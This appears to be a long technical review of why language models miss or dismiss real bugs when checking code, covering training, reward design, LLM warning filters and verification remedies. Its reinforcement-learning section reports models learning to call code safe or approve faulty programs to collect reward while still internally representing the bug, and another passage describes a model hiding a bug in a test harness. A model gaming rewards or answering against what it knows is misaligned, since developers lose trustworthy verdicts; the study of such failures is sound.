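With thinking mode off, the training seems to have made the model more likely to report violations, but no better at telling them from sound programs. It caught 7.3 percentage points more of the violations but correctly judged only 80.0% of the sound programs, down 10.7 points. The average of the two accuracies fell from about 70% to 68%. On programs without data races, accuracy dropped from 83.0% to 57.5%. The average rose only with thinking mode on, reaching 72.7%.

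### Which part of the training mattered?

Bayer and colleagues tried 28 configurations in all. The next table gives the share of violations caught in the most informative ones.

| Training material for Qwen3-8B | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3,208 manifest-bug traces, in Soteria's HTML format | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| Manifest-bug traces as plain text | 53.7% | 33.2% |
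| 5,048 traces, mostly of latent bugs | 50.2% | 62.2% |
| All 34,495 traces, including those without bugs | 39.9% | 48.4% |
| The C source of the 3,208 programs, without traces | 40.2% | Not tested |
| None, but two example traces in the prompt | 41.1% | Not tested |

Training on the source code alone made the model worse, so the gain from 49.4% to 56.7% must come from something in the traces. Bayer and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their main result of 67.3%, but they did not test the source-only model with thinking mode on. Thinking mode greatly changed the effect of the traces, so it might also change the effect of training on source code alone.

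Training on more traces did not help. After training on all of them, the model did worse than before training with thinking mode off and about the same with it on. Most of those traces contain no manifest bug, so this result can't separate the effect of quantity from that of content. The set with mostly latent bugs still worked well with thinking mode on, which suggests that the model can also learn from bugs that appear only on some inputs.

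The plain-text traces came from removing the HTML tags, which mark how the parts of the log nest inside each other. With thinking mode on, the model trained on these traces caught only 33.2% of the violations, mostly because it often failed to finish, leaving 45% of its answers without a verdict. It was right in 43.9% of all its answers, or about 80% of those with a verdict. The model trained on HTML traces was right in 83.9% of its finished answers. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the nested tags give the model's reasoning a structure to follow, but they did not test this separately.

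Choosing the best of 28 configurations on the same 500 tasks used to measure the result also favours configurations that scored well by luck. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole 17.9-point gain over the untrained model with thinking mode off, but it could explain the three-point difference between HTML and plain text.

### Which failures did the training repair?

The only published comparison of answers before and after training uses the array search that reads past its last element. In this program, the trained model worked out how large the index could become and so caught an edge case it had missed before training.

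Nobody has sorted the trained model's remaining misses by kind. The 27% figure for dismissed findings comes from a judge that read only answers from the 14 untrained models, so the effect of the training on dismissals is unknown.

The training and the longer reasoning probably reduced other kinds of miss as well as dismissals. Out of 250 violating programs, the untrained Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off wrongly approved about 120. The trained model with thinking mode on wrongly approved about 50 and reached no verdict on about 32. Even counting all 32 of those as misses, the total fell by about 38. If 27% of the original 120 misses were dismissals, removing every one would have cut the total by only about 32. However, Qwen3-8B may have dismissed more or fewer bugs than the average model.

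With thinking mode on, training raised detection by 24.0 points on data races, 22.5 on memory safety, 21.5 on overflow, 16.5 on reachability and 12.0 on termination. Missed edge cases and dismissals were both common among the untrained models' misses on the first three properties, so these results don't show which of the two training reduced. Soteria does not check for data races, so the gain there means the model must have learned something more general than a list of errors. The example trace also suggests this, because the benchmark's memory-safety prompt includes an instruction to ignore reads of uninitialised memory.

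Running the same judge over Qwen3-8B's misses from before and after training would answer the question directly and take fewer than 200 classifications.

### Rewarding correct bug reports

Reinforcement learning, unlike continued pretraining, grades the model's verdicts. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an early result, from 2024, in which trained critic models caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that didn't exist.

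A poorly chosen reward can train a model to miss bugs. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on vulnerable C and C++ code and its repaired versions. When the reward depended on naming the right type of weakness, the model soon learned to call nearly everything safe, because it was easier to be right about safe code than to identify the exact weakness.

A simplified version shows the incentive. Suppose that the right type earns +1, a correct "safe" also earns +1, and every other answer earns −1. If the model believes with probability *v* that the code is vulnerable, and would name the right type with probability *t* if it is, then:

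- Reporting a vulnerability earns 2*vt* − 1 on average.
- Answering "safe" earns 1 − 2*v* on average.

Reporting a vulnerability gives a higher expected score than reporting none only when *v*, the probability that the code is vulnerable, exceeds 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the probability that the model names the right type of vulnerability. A model that names the right type half the time therefore scores better by reporting only if it is more than 67% sure the code is vulnerable. If it names the right type one time in five, it needs to be more than 83% sure.

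Rewarding the model for the right yes-or-no answer also failed, because it reinforced lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. Rewarding it for explanations that matched the real cause worked better. With the best version, the model identified 26.0% of vulnerabilities, up from 8.6%. It also still reported the old flaw in 10.0% of repaired functions, up from 4.9%. These last two figures understate false alarms because they leave out reports of other flaws in repaired code.

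In one case, the trained model noticed that a Linux function for building a string could fail to allocate memory and return a null pointer. A version that had first been trained too much on worked answers missed this. The first model had learned to consider failed allocations, although SV-COMP's rules exclude them for `malloc`.

Other projects check more of the answer. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) rewards a model for its verdict, the evidence it cites and the type of weakness it names, and gives no reward for a report that its software can't parse. That last rule would also discourage a model from reasoning for so long that it runs out of space. Lu and colleagues used a rule to check whether the model's chain of causes is complete, and a judge to check where the chain ends.

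Another problem arises because a bug report is easier to check than the answer "correct". In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied training that rewards a bug report only if its counterexample works, but rewards the answer "correct" without checking it. They trained two small code models on short Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug.

Before this training, 73.5% of one model's counterexamples worked. If a working counterexample and the answer "correct" both get a reward of 1, the model averages 0.735 when it reports a bug in a faulty program and always gets 1 when it approves the program, so training pushes it to approve faulty programs. To make reporting the bug more rewarding on average, the reward for a working counterexample has to be more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times the reward for "correct".

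Both models almost stopped reporting bugs when the expected reward for reporting one was slightly below the reward for answering "correct". When the expected reward was twice the reward for "correct", they kept reporting bugs and still accepted 79% and 78% of the correct programs after training. When it was three times as high, they caught 93% and 87% of the faulty programs but called about half of the correct ones buggy. In one run on faulty programs alone, the model ended up calling every correct program buggy.

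Bottman and Oblomkov also looked inside models that had stopped answering honestly, though on a logic task rather than on code. The task was to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish problems where the statement followed from problems where it didn't. After the training, the models almost always answered that the statement followed, but given a random problem of each kind, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. This shows that a reward can stop a model's answers from reflecting information it still represents, but nobody has shown that the models in the C benchmark dismiss bugs for this reason.

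## When does a second check throw away a real bug?

Many code-analysis systems work in two stages. First, a conventional static analyser or a language model collects suspected bugs. A language model then filters out the ones it classifies as false alarms. If this filter discards a real bug, the developer never hears of it, even though the first stage found it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that discarding a warning amounts to a "holds" verdict on one suspected error, because it asserts that no run can trigger that error. A model can get this verdict wrong in the same ways as a verdict on a whole program.

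### How the losses multiply

Suppose some code contains 100 real bugs. The finder reports 80 of them and 320 false alarms. The filter keeps 85% of the real bugs it receives and removes 95% of the false alarms.

| | Real bugs reported | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder alone | 80 | 320 | 20% | 80% |
| Finder and filter | 68 | 16 | 81% | 68% |

The system's recall is the product of the two rates, 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The developer reads 84 reports instead of 400, but the number of missed bugs rises from 20 to 32 because the filter throws away 12 that the finder caught. Each further filter multiplies recall by the share of real bugs it keeps, so three filters that each keep 95% together keep about 86%.

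The 85% depends partly on which bugs the finder passes on. A better finder may pass on subtler bugs, which are easier to dismiss by mistake. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) also describes model-based filters as highly sensitive to prompt wording and to how the system divides up the material it submits.

### A safety check that doesn't always run

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, built a filter called BugLens. It handles warnings about data from an untrusted user that reaches a sensitive operation, such as indexing an array, without an effective check. When the researchers simply asked models whether a warning was real, the models often took the presence of a check as proof of safety. The function below, adapted from one of their examples, shows the danger:

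```c
int limit_count(int enabled, int count) {
    if (enabled != 0 && count > MAX_ITEMS) {
        return MAX_ITEMS;
    }
    return count;
}
```

If `enabled` is zero, the function returns `count` unchanged, however large it is. A model that checks only for the comparison with `MAX_ITEMS` will discard a real bug. Even with `enabled` set, the function can return `MAX_ITEMS` itself. That is a safe element count for an array of that length, but as an index it is one past the end.

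A function in the kernel's sound code has the same weakness. It looks up a control using a number and an index that the user supplies. If the number is zero, the function searches a list and compares the index with the range of each entry. Otherwise, it looks the control up by number and never checks the index.

Models also confused checking a value with replacing it. Suppose a program computes `u = v + 1`, forces `u` into the range 0 to 100, and then uses both variables. Changing `u` puts no limit on `v`, but a model may assume it does and discard a warning about `v`.

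Giving a model a checklist can make its judgements worse. In a pilot test on 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gave a model facts from a static analyser. The model judged 10 pairs correctly without the facts and 11 with them. When the same facts came as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 right, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. Several times, the model had already judged the code correctly but changed its answer because of a note from the analyser. The test is small, but a filter that works through a fixed list of possible safeguards could fail in the same way.

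### BugLens, stage by stage

Suture, a static analyser for the Linux kernel, produced 251 warnings, of which 24 were real bugs. BugLens, using OpenAI's o3-mini to check those warnings, kept all 24 real bugs and only 9 of the 227 false alarms, which raised precision from 0.10 to 0.72. An earlier, partly manual review of the same warnings kept 25 false alarms and threw away four of the 24 real bugs.

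BugLens's perfect recall is probably slightly overstated. The researchers found the four extra bugs by examining the warnings that BugLens kept, so a real bug that both BugLens and the human reviewers had discarded would still count as a false alarm. Such misses do happen, as Li, Zhou and colleagues showed when they later rediscovered a confirmed vulnerability that manual review and a model-based filter had both overlooked.

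The result also depended heavily on the model. In BugLens's first stage, the model must ignore any checks in the code and work out what an attacker could do with complete control of the suspicious value. BugLens discards the warning if the attacker could do nothing harmful. A second stage then works out whether the checks prevent the error. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on 120 warnings, 22 of them real. Subtracting each model's first-stage losses from its total losses shows at which stage it lost bugs, assuming the first stage behaved the same way in both tests.

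| Model | Real bugs lost in first stage | Real bugs lost in second stage | False alarms left after first stage, of 98 | False alarms left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| o1 | 0 | 3 | 39 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 0 | 71 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 12 | 73 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 13 | 31 | 2 |

With the full procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet discarded more than half of the 22 real bugs, and all of these losses happened while they were judging the checks. When simply asked whether the warning was real, Claude had discarded only one real bug, but it had also kept 51 false alarms. Analysing the checks made it far more likely to discard warnings, both real and false. o3-mini instead discarded 18 real bugs with the simple question and none with the full procedure.

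BugLens tells the model to ignore checks in the code during the first stage, which keeps it from dismissing real bugs too early. Without that instruction, o3-mini dismissed five real bugs at this stage instead of none, although it also let through only 13 false alarms instead of 38. Much of the benefit of BugLens comes from postponing the question models most often get wrong, which is whether a check prevents the bug.

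### Recall on test suites and in a company's code

In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of catching a filter's mistakes. The first runs the model several times and checks whether the verdicts agree. The second gives the model the reasoning from each run and has it choose a verdict. With these methods, the reasoning models they tested kept at least 98% of the real bugs and removed at least 94.8% of the false alarms on each of three test suites.

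A loss of 2% or less is very good, but a bug counted as caught if the system flagged it either for repair or for a person's attention, so an uncertain result could still count as a catch. Also, one of the suites was Juliet, and o4-mini could often identify its test programs even after the researchers had removed the identifying details. The researchers therefore base their general claims mainly on FormAI, a collection of AI-generated C programs that they labelled themselves.

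They also had a model write programs meant to trigger each suspected flaw. An automatic validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm, so a valid trigger is strong evidence of a real bug. The lack of a valid trigger is much weaker evidence of a false alarm, because the model may have failed to find the right input.

Filters lost more bugs in industrial code. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* used 433 warnings from the advertising software of the Chinese company Tencent, 105 of which pointed to real bugs. In the most accurate method, a static analyser supplies the conditions along a path through the code, and a model judges whether any run of the program could satisfy them.

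| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept | Real bugs lost, of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 75% | 26 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 98% | 79% | 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95% | 86% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% | 13 |

The abstract calls this recall high, but the discussion says it is below the 90% that companies expect. The models that removed the most false alarms also removed the most real bugs.

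A filter's recall on one set of warnings can be a poor guide to its recall on another. The study also tested LLM4SA, whose developers, Wen and colleagues (2024), had reported a recall of 94.64% on warnings from Juliet and 11 real projects. On the Tencent warnings, it kept between 65% and 86% of the real bugs, depending on the model. The models and the kinds of bug differed as well as the code, so we can't attribute the whole drop to industrial software being harder.

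### Letting a formal tool decide

Evident, the system that Li, Zhou and colleagues built, takes the decision away from the model. It handles each warning as follows:

1. The model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the necessary objects and calls the suspicious code. The harness must let every number that an attacker could control take any value of its type.
2. Software checks that the inputs keep their full ranges and that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation and the reported steps leading to it. If a check fails, the model can revise the harness.
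3. Frama-C/Eva, a formal analyser that accounts for every possible run of the program it receives, looks for the reported error.
4. Evident discards the warning only if the harness passes the checks and Eva rules out the error. Otherwise, including when Eva runs out of time, it keeps the warning.

The second step exists because a model can hide a bug while building the harness. In one case, the model correctly left an index unrestricted, but then added a test that ended the program if the index was too large, so Eva would never have examined the values the warning was about. A model that dismisses a bug in prose can make the same unsupported assumption, but in a harness the assumption is written as code, so software can detect it.

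The researchers compared Evident with BugLens and the coding agent Codex on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, 40 of them real bugs.

| System and model | False alarms removed, of 160 | Real bugs removed, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Evident, GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
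| BugLens, GLM-5.1 | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| Evident, GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
| BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |
| Evident, GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |

Accuracy is a poor way to rank these systems, because a filter that discarded all 200 warnings would lose every bug and still score 80%, higher than any of them. One of the older methods in the Tencent study discarded every warning and scored 76%.

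Telling Codex to avoid missing bugs led it to discard seven fewer real bugs, with only one extra false alarm. Part of the gain came from warnings on which Codex gave no verdict. There were four of these, up from one, and all four were real bugs. Codex still discarded 11 real bugs.

BugLens did much worse here than in its own evaluation, but the tests differ. The researchers switched off BugLens's first stage, which judges whether an error could do harm, and counted a warning as real whenever the reported error could occur. This broader definition probably explains why so many warnings in the set count as real bugs, and some of the 14 that BugLens lost with GPT-5.5 may be errors that its designers would have called harmless.

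Variants of Evident with fewer restrictions on GPT-5.5 lost real bugs. When the model could choose the input values and no software checked the harness, the system lost nine, eight of them because the model had made a range too narrow. Requiring full ranges cut the loss to one, and checking the harness cut it to zero. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision after seeing Eva's results, it discarded four real bugs and removed fewer false alarms than Eva did alone. It misapplied C's integer rules in three of those four cases, and in the other it dismissed Eva's alarm after judging the operation safe.

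Evident lost none of the 40 real bugs, but even if the bugs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 7%. The researchers also developed the harness checks on the same 200 warnings they used in the evaluation, though with harnesses from a different model. Evident also leaves more work for people. With GPT-5.5, 98 warnings remained, and 58 of them were false.

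### "Only report serious problems"

A system can also lose real bugs without a separate filter, if its instructions tell the finder to limit what it reports. A prompt that asks a model both to find all issues and to report only severe ones can lower recall, according to gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's advice on prompting. Claude Opus 4.7 follows such wording more literally than its predecessor did, especially at low effort.

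Tabbit reproduces a review prompt, credited to Anthropic's documentation, that instructs the model to report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, and leave the filtering to a later step. The stated reason is that "it is better to surface a finding that later gets filtered out" than to drop a real bug silently. A finding that reaches a later step can leave a record, but if the model withholds it, the developer can't tell whether the model noticed anything.

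CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, attributes a disappointing result with Opus 4.8 to the model following instructions literally. Opus 4.8 reported 29 critical findings and 81 major ones, compared with 35 and 119 from CodeRabbit's existing combination of models. But minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled, which is unlikely if the model was obeying an instruction to report only severe problems. Opus 4.8 may instead have rated the same problems as less severe. In that case, a severity threshold would remove real bugs even if the model had found and described every one.

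A threshold also gives the model a legitimate reason to drop a finding as harmless in practice. Models use the same reason to explain away violations within a single answer.

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a product in which several agents look for different kinds of problem, and a verification step then removes false alarms. Users can add rules that limit what is reported, such as listing at most five minor issues and giving the number of others. They can also tell the reviewer to comment on certain files "only if near-certain and severe". Developers can see from the count that the first rule has left issues out, but they get no sign when the second has done so.

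Human teams also set thresholds. Klieber and colleagues note that teams commonly review only the most severe warnings from a static analyser, which leaves an unknown risk in the warnings they skip.

### Measuring the loss at each stage

Feedback from users won't reveal these losses. Anthropic collects ratings on the comments that its reviewer posts, but nobody can rate a comment that the system never posted. Measuring the loss requires a record of what each stage discarded:

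1. Run the system on code with known bugs and save every suspected bug after each stage, including any that the finder marks as minor.
2. For each known bug, find the first stage whose output no longer contains it. Bugs missing from the finder's own list need a better finder, and those that disappear later need a better filter.
3. On code without known bugs, take a random sample of the discarded findings and have people check them.

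*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a screening system for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent. The system's last filter kept 103 of 104 real vulnerabilities in a test set, so improving it could have saved at most one more. The first stage, which selects the skills to analyse, had a recall of only about 89%. Almost all of its misses occurred because it skipped JavaScript files ending in `.mjs` or `.cjs`.

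The paper also reports results for model-based filters. A model that was given only a few lines around each suspicious operation kept 90.5% of the real vulnerabilities, with a precision of 60.0%. A model that judged the whole function raised precision to 66.5% but kept only 63.5% of the real vulnerabilities.

In the same study, none of 50 randomly chosen discarded findings was a real vulnerability, which puts the share of real ones among all discards below 5.8% with 95% confidence. Even a share that small can include a large fraction of the real bugs, because a filter usually discards far more findings than it keeps. If a filter keeps *K* real bugs and discards *D* findings, of which a share *q* are real, its recall (the share of real bugs it keeps) is *K*/(*K* + *qD*).

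In the example at the start of this section, the filter kept 68 real bugs and discarded 316 findings, of which 12 (3.8%) were real. It had lost 15% of the real bugs it received, yet a random sample of 50 discards would contain none of them about one time in eight. If a sample contained no real bugs, there could still be about 18 among the discards, which would make the filter's recall as low as 79%.

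### What false alarms cost developers

Developers use filters because checking every warning takes a lot of time. Tencent's developers and reviewers spend about 10 minutes on a warning in each round of inspection, and a second person checks any warning that the first calls false. Before the researchers removed unusable records, more than 90% of the warnings were false. Models can also produce many unhelpful comments. In a CodeRabbit test, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of the known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that models reviewing hardware designs rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs.

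In the Tencent data, the filter using Claude Opus 4 discarded about 322 of the 433 warnings, including 13 real bugs. Inspecting those 322 at 10 to 20 minutes each would have taken 54 to 107 hours, or roughly four to eight hours for each bug lost. On time alone, the filter is worthwhile if a missed bug takes less than that to deal with later. That might be true of a crash in an advertising system, but a security hole could take far longer.

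Discarding warnings saves less time if the model explains its verdicts. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* reports that explanations cut the time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. At that speed, discarding the 322 warnings would save only about 16 hours, or an hour and a quarter for each lost bug. A team could instead read every warning and use the model's verdicts to decide which to read first.

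## Which remedy fits which failure?

Failing to consider the input that triggers a bug calls for a different remedy from finding the bug and then explaining it away. The failure counts from the C benchmark put an upper limit on how much each remedy could achieve.

### How much each remedy could gain

In the run that Bayer and colleagues analysed, 14 models each checked 250 violating programs, giving about 3,500 verdicts. The judge labelled 474 of the wrong verdicts as missed edge cases. If a remedy corrected all 474 and changed nothing else, the share of violations caught would rise by 474/3,500, or 13.5 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for the other main failures and for each property, where the denominator is about 700.

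| Property | Missed edge cases | Dismissals | Wrong steps | Quantifier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 13.5 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Memory safety | 26.6 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Overflow | 12.1 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| Termination | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 9.4 |
| Reachability | 12.6 | 7.1 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| Data races | 15.1 | 10.3 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

For termination, the failures rank in exactly the reverse of their overall order. Someone who checks only whether programs terminate should start with quantifier errors, which hardly matter for memory safety. For reachability, wrong steps do almost as much harm as missed edge cases.

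Real gains would be smaller, because a model that considers the right input can still make a wrong step or dismiss the defect it finds. By the earlier estimate, models dismissed about 11% of the defects they found. At that rate they would dismiss about 52 of the 474 newly noticed defects, which would cut the gain from 13.5 points to 12.1, before subtracting any defects lost to wrong steps.

The order of dismissals and wrong steps is also uncertain. If a quarter of the answers labelled as dismissals were really wrong steps, the ceiling for dismissals would fall to 6.3 points and that for wrong steps would rise to 8.0.

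The pooled figures mostly describe weak models. The eight strongest models missed about 14% of the violations, so all the remedies together could raise their detection rate by only about 14 percentage points. The ceilings also don't account for sound programs that a remedy wrongly rejects. If a remedy catches 8 points more of the violations but rejects 8 points more of the sound programs, the average of the two accuracies doesn't change.

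### Four failures and their remedies

| Failure | Remedy | Why it fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed edge case | Software that explores paths or generates tests | The model can usually trace a run once it has the input | The software may run out of time or never hit a rare input |
| Wrong step | A tool that does the calculation | The tool computes exactly | The model may ask for the wrong calculation |
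| Quantifier error | A witness suited to the verdict | One run that ends is not a witness for either verdict | The model may be right and still write a faulty witness |
| Dismissal | A record of findings, compared afterwards with the quoted property | Practical harm plays no part in the comparison | The model may record a false claim about unseen code |

Software that lists the code's paths can help with missed edge cases, because it will not skip a path through inattention. Telling the model to be careful is not enough, because when Wu and colleagues told a model to go through the code line by line, it still left out error-handling paths.

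The best way to generate inputs depends on the bug. In the array search that reads past element 1,023, nearly every random array triggers the violation. In the ten-element program from the start of this report, only the input 10 triggers the bug. A million random inputs would have about a 0.02% chance of including it, whereas symbolic execution would collect the conditions `i <= 10` and `i >= 10` and solve them at once. Models can also be trained on symbolic execution traces, which helped Qwen3-8B most when thinking mode was on.

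When a model's reasoning contains a wrong step, a tool can help by doing the arithmetic or checking the finished argument. A 2026 talk abstract from PLDI, a programming-languages conference, describes software that turns a code-reading agent's answer into formal claims and checks the steps with verification tools. On 20 questions about whether two programs are equivalent, the checks caught six of the agent's eight wrong judgements. With only eight cases, the true catch rate could be from about 35% to 97%.

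### Asking for the right witness

A quantifier error becomes easier to see when each verdict needs its own kind of evidence:

- For "some run never ends", the model must give a state the program can reach and a series of steps that leads back to the same state.
- For "every run ends", it must name a whole number that falls on every pass through the loop and cannot go below zero.

Mistral Large 3 approved the loop with the arbitrary boolean because the loop can end at any point, but that is neither kind of evidence. Trying to name a number that falls on every pass would also fail, since `x` can stay at 0 from one pass to the next.

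The same demand would have exposed the wrong step in Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning about the loop with two integers, because `i` decreases in only one of the loop's three branches and so cannot serve as the falling number.

In the tests by Sultan and colleagues, rejecting every answer without a witness that a tool could confirm would have discarded most of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" verdicts. The lack of a confirmed witness is therefore a better reason to recheck the answer than to answer "holds". Asking for the exact inputs on which a program runs forever is simpler, and models supplied them correctly much more often on short programs.

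### Semi-formal reasoning

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, require evidence for every verdict without using a formal proof language. In their method, semi-formal reasoning, the model fills in a template in ordinary English. Their main task is to decide whether two patches for the same software issue produce the same test results. The template for it has five parts:

1. A definition: the patches are equivalent if every relevant test gives the same result with both.
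2. Premises: what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. Claims: for each test, whether it passes with each patch, with a trace of the code to support the answer.
4. A counterexample if the model thinks the patches differ, or an argument that none exists if it thinks they are equivalent.
5. A conclusion drawn from the definition.

One pair of patches changed how Django shows the last two digits of an early year such as 476. The first patch calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and the second takes the remainder after dividing the year by 100. Without the template, the model reasoned that `format` would give "0476", whose last two characters are "76", and concluded that the patches were equivalent.

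With the template, the model had to trace the call, so it looked up `format`. The file defines its own `format` function, which Python uses instead of the built-in one. That function expects a date, and passing it the number 476 causes an error. The first patch therefore fails the test and the second passes. The template helped here by making the model read the function's definition instead of guessing what it did.

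The agents could read the repository but not run its code or tests. Ugare and Chandra also gave templates to agents that had to find the faulty lines behind a failing Java test, and to agents that answered questions about code. The table gives the percentage of right answers for agents with and without a template. In the faulty-line task, a bug counts as solved if the agent's first five guesses cover every part of the real repair.

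| Task | Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| 200 patches compared with a correct one | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| 200 patches compared with a correct one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Faulty lines, 43 bugs in smaller programs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 72.1 |
| Faulty lines, 90 bugs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
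| Faulty lines, 90 bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| 15 questions about code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3 | 87.0 |
| 15 questions about code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 84.8 |

With the template, Opus 4.5 improved on every task, while Sonnet 4.5 improved clearly only on the patches. Some gains come from only a few cases. The rise from 43.3% to 47.8%, for instance, is four more bugs out of 90. The template also made the work longer, with Opus 4.5 averaging 28 steps instead of 10 on the difficult pairs.

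The total for the difficult pairs covers two kinds of error, and only one resembles a missed bug. Calling two patches equivalent when they differ is like missing a bug, because the model has overlooked a test that would tell them apart. Calling equivalent patches different is like raising a false alarm. The published percentages imply that 70 of the pairs differed and 100 were equivalent. With the template, Opus 4.5 judged 12 of the differing pairs equivalent, down from 15, and 7 of the equivalent pairs different, down from 22. Most of the improvement was therefore in errors that resemble false alarms, and chance could explain the drop of three in those that resemble misses.

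Ugare and Chandra write that the template prevents an agent from skipping cases or making unsupported claims, but their error analysis shows agents doing both even when using it. In the comparison of 200 patches, Opus 4.5 sometimes assumed what a function does without tracing it, or guessed how an outside library behaves from its function names. It also sometimes found a real difference between two patches but dismissed it, wrongly deciding that it could not affect the tests.

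A longer argument can also make a wrong answer more convincing. On one question about code, Opus 4.5 traced five functions and found an edge case that seemed to need a check. It missed that later code already handled the case, and confidently gave the wrong answer.

### Recording a finding before judging it

A template for dismissals should separate what the program does from whether that matters. For Devstral 2's 41-byte write, the record could look like this:

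1. Object: the structure `s`, 40 bytes, numbered 0 to 39.
2. Operation: `memset` writes bytes 0 to 40.
3. Rule, quoted from the prompt: there must be "no execution of the program on which an invalid pointer dereference occurs". An access outside the object is invalid.
4. Comparison: byte 40 lies outside the range 0 to 39, so the operation breaks the rule.
5. Verdict: violated.

Devstral 2 got the sizes right in its answer, so it could probably have filled in the first two lines. Ordinary software could then compare the sizes and derive the verdict. Devstral 2's observation that the extra byte would not cause a crash might be useful in a comment, but it could not change the verdict.

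The choice of fields matters because the model could otherwise repeat its excuse in the record. If line 4 were "Is this write valid?", Devstral 2 could answer "yes, it is still within the stack". The second sentence of line 3 is also necessary, because the benchmark's prompt never defined "invalid".

A related precaution is to hide the conclusion from the model while it gathers evidence. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs the reasons for a repair from the issue report and the repository. The finished patch is hidden during this stage so that it can't be used to justify earlier decisions after the fact. A code checker could similarly be asked only to list suspicious operations in one request, and to judge them in another.

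That system leaves out evidence from lines of thought the agent abandoned. A record meant to prevent the agent from dismissing real bugs should keep that evidence, because an abandoned suspicion may point to one. The instructions should ask for every finding for the same reason, and CodeRabbit reports that conservative wording lowers Claude Opus 5's recall.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes a working process with a similar order. Agents write their findings to a file with fixed fields, and software checks the file's format but not whether the findings are correct. A fresh agent then checks each finding against the source code. Because the findings are written down, reviewers can see what the last agent rejects, but that agent can still discard a real bug.

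These designs either make it harder for a model to dismiss a bug or make the dismissal easier to notice, but nobody has measured how many of the 292 dismissals in the C benchmark they would prevent. People can also search a model's reasoning for findings it dropped, but only if the reasoning is visible.

### How VERA audits a record

Hu and colleagues built VERA, the most developed system of this kind, which targets flaws in how C and C++ code handles memory and other resources. The function below, adapted from their example, shows how it works.

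```c
void drop_item(struct cache *c, int id) {
    struct item *item = find_item(c, id);
    if (item == NULL) return;
    unlink_item(c, id);  /* removes the item */
    item->users--;
    if (item->users == 0) {
        free(item->label);
        free(item);
        write_log("dropped %d: %s", id, item->label);
    }
}
```

The function releases `item` and then reads `item->label` for the log, which is a use-after-free error. The comment is misleading because `unlink_item` only removes the number from an index and releases nothing.

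VERA makes the model fill in a record with four blocks. In this example, the model recorded the following:

1. Scope: the pointer `item`, a release of `item` by `unlink_item`, and a read of `item->users`. The model left out the two real calls to `free` and the final read.
2. State changes: `item` starts as allocated, and `unlink_item` changes it to freed.
3. Checks: use-after-free identified, at the read of `item->users`.
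4. Verdict: vulnerable.

The verdict is right, but the reason is wrong, and a programmer who trusted that reason would repair the wrong line. VERA then audits the record in eight stages. Six use software for most or all of the work, and two rely on a language model. To measure how well each stage works, Hu and colleagues inserted 2,768 known errors of 13 kinds into records with no serious errors, then counted how many were caught by the stage meant to catch them. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of error and, in stages 2 and 7, different judge models.

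| Stage | What it checks | Main method | Inserted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scope matches the variables and operations in the code | Software | 53–68% |
| 2 | No claim rests on assumptions from outside the code | Model | 20–100% |
| 3 | Every path in the trace is one the record has declared | Software | 100% |
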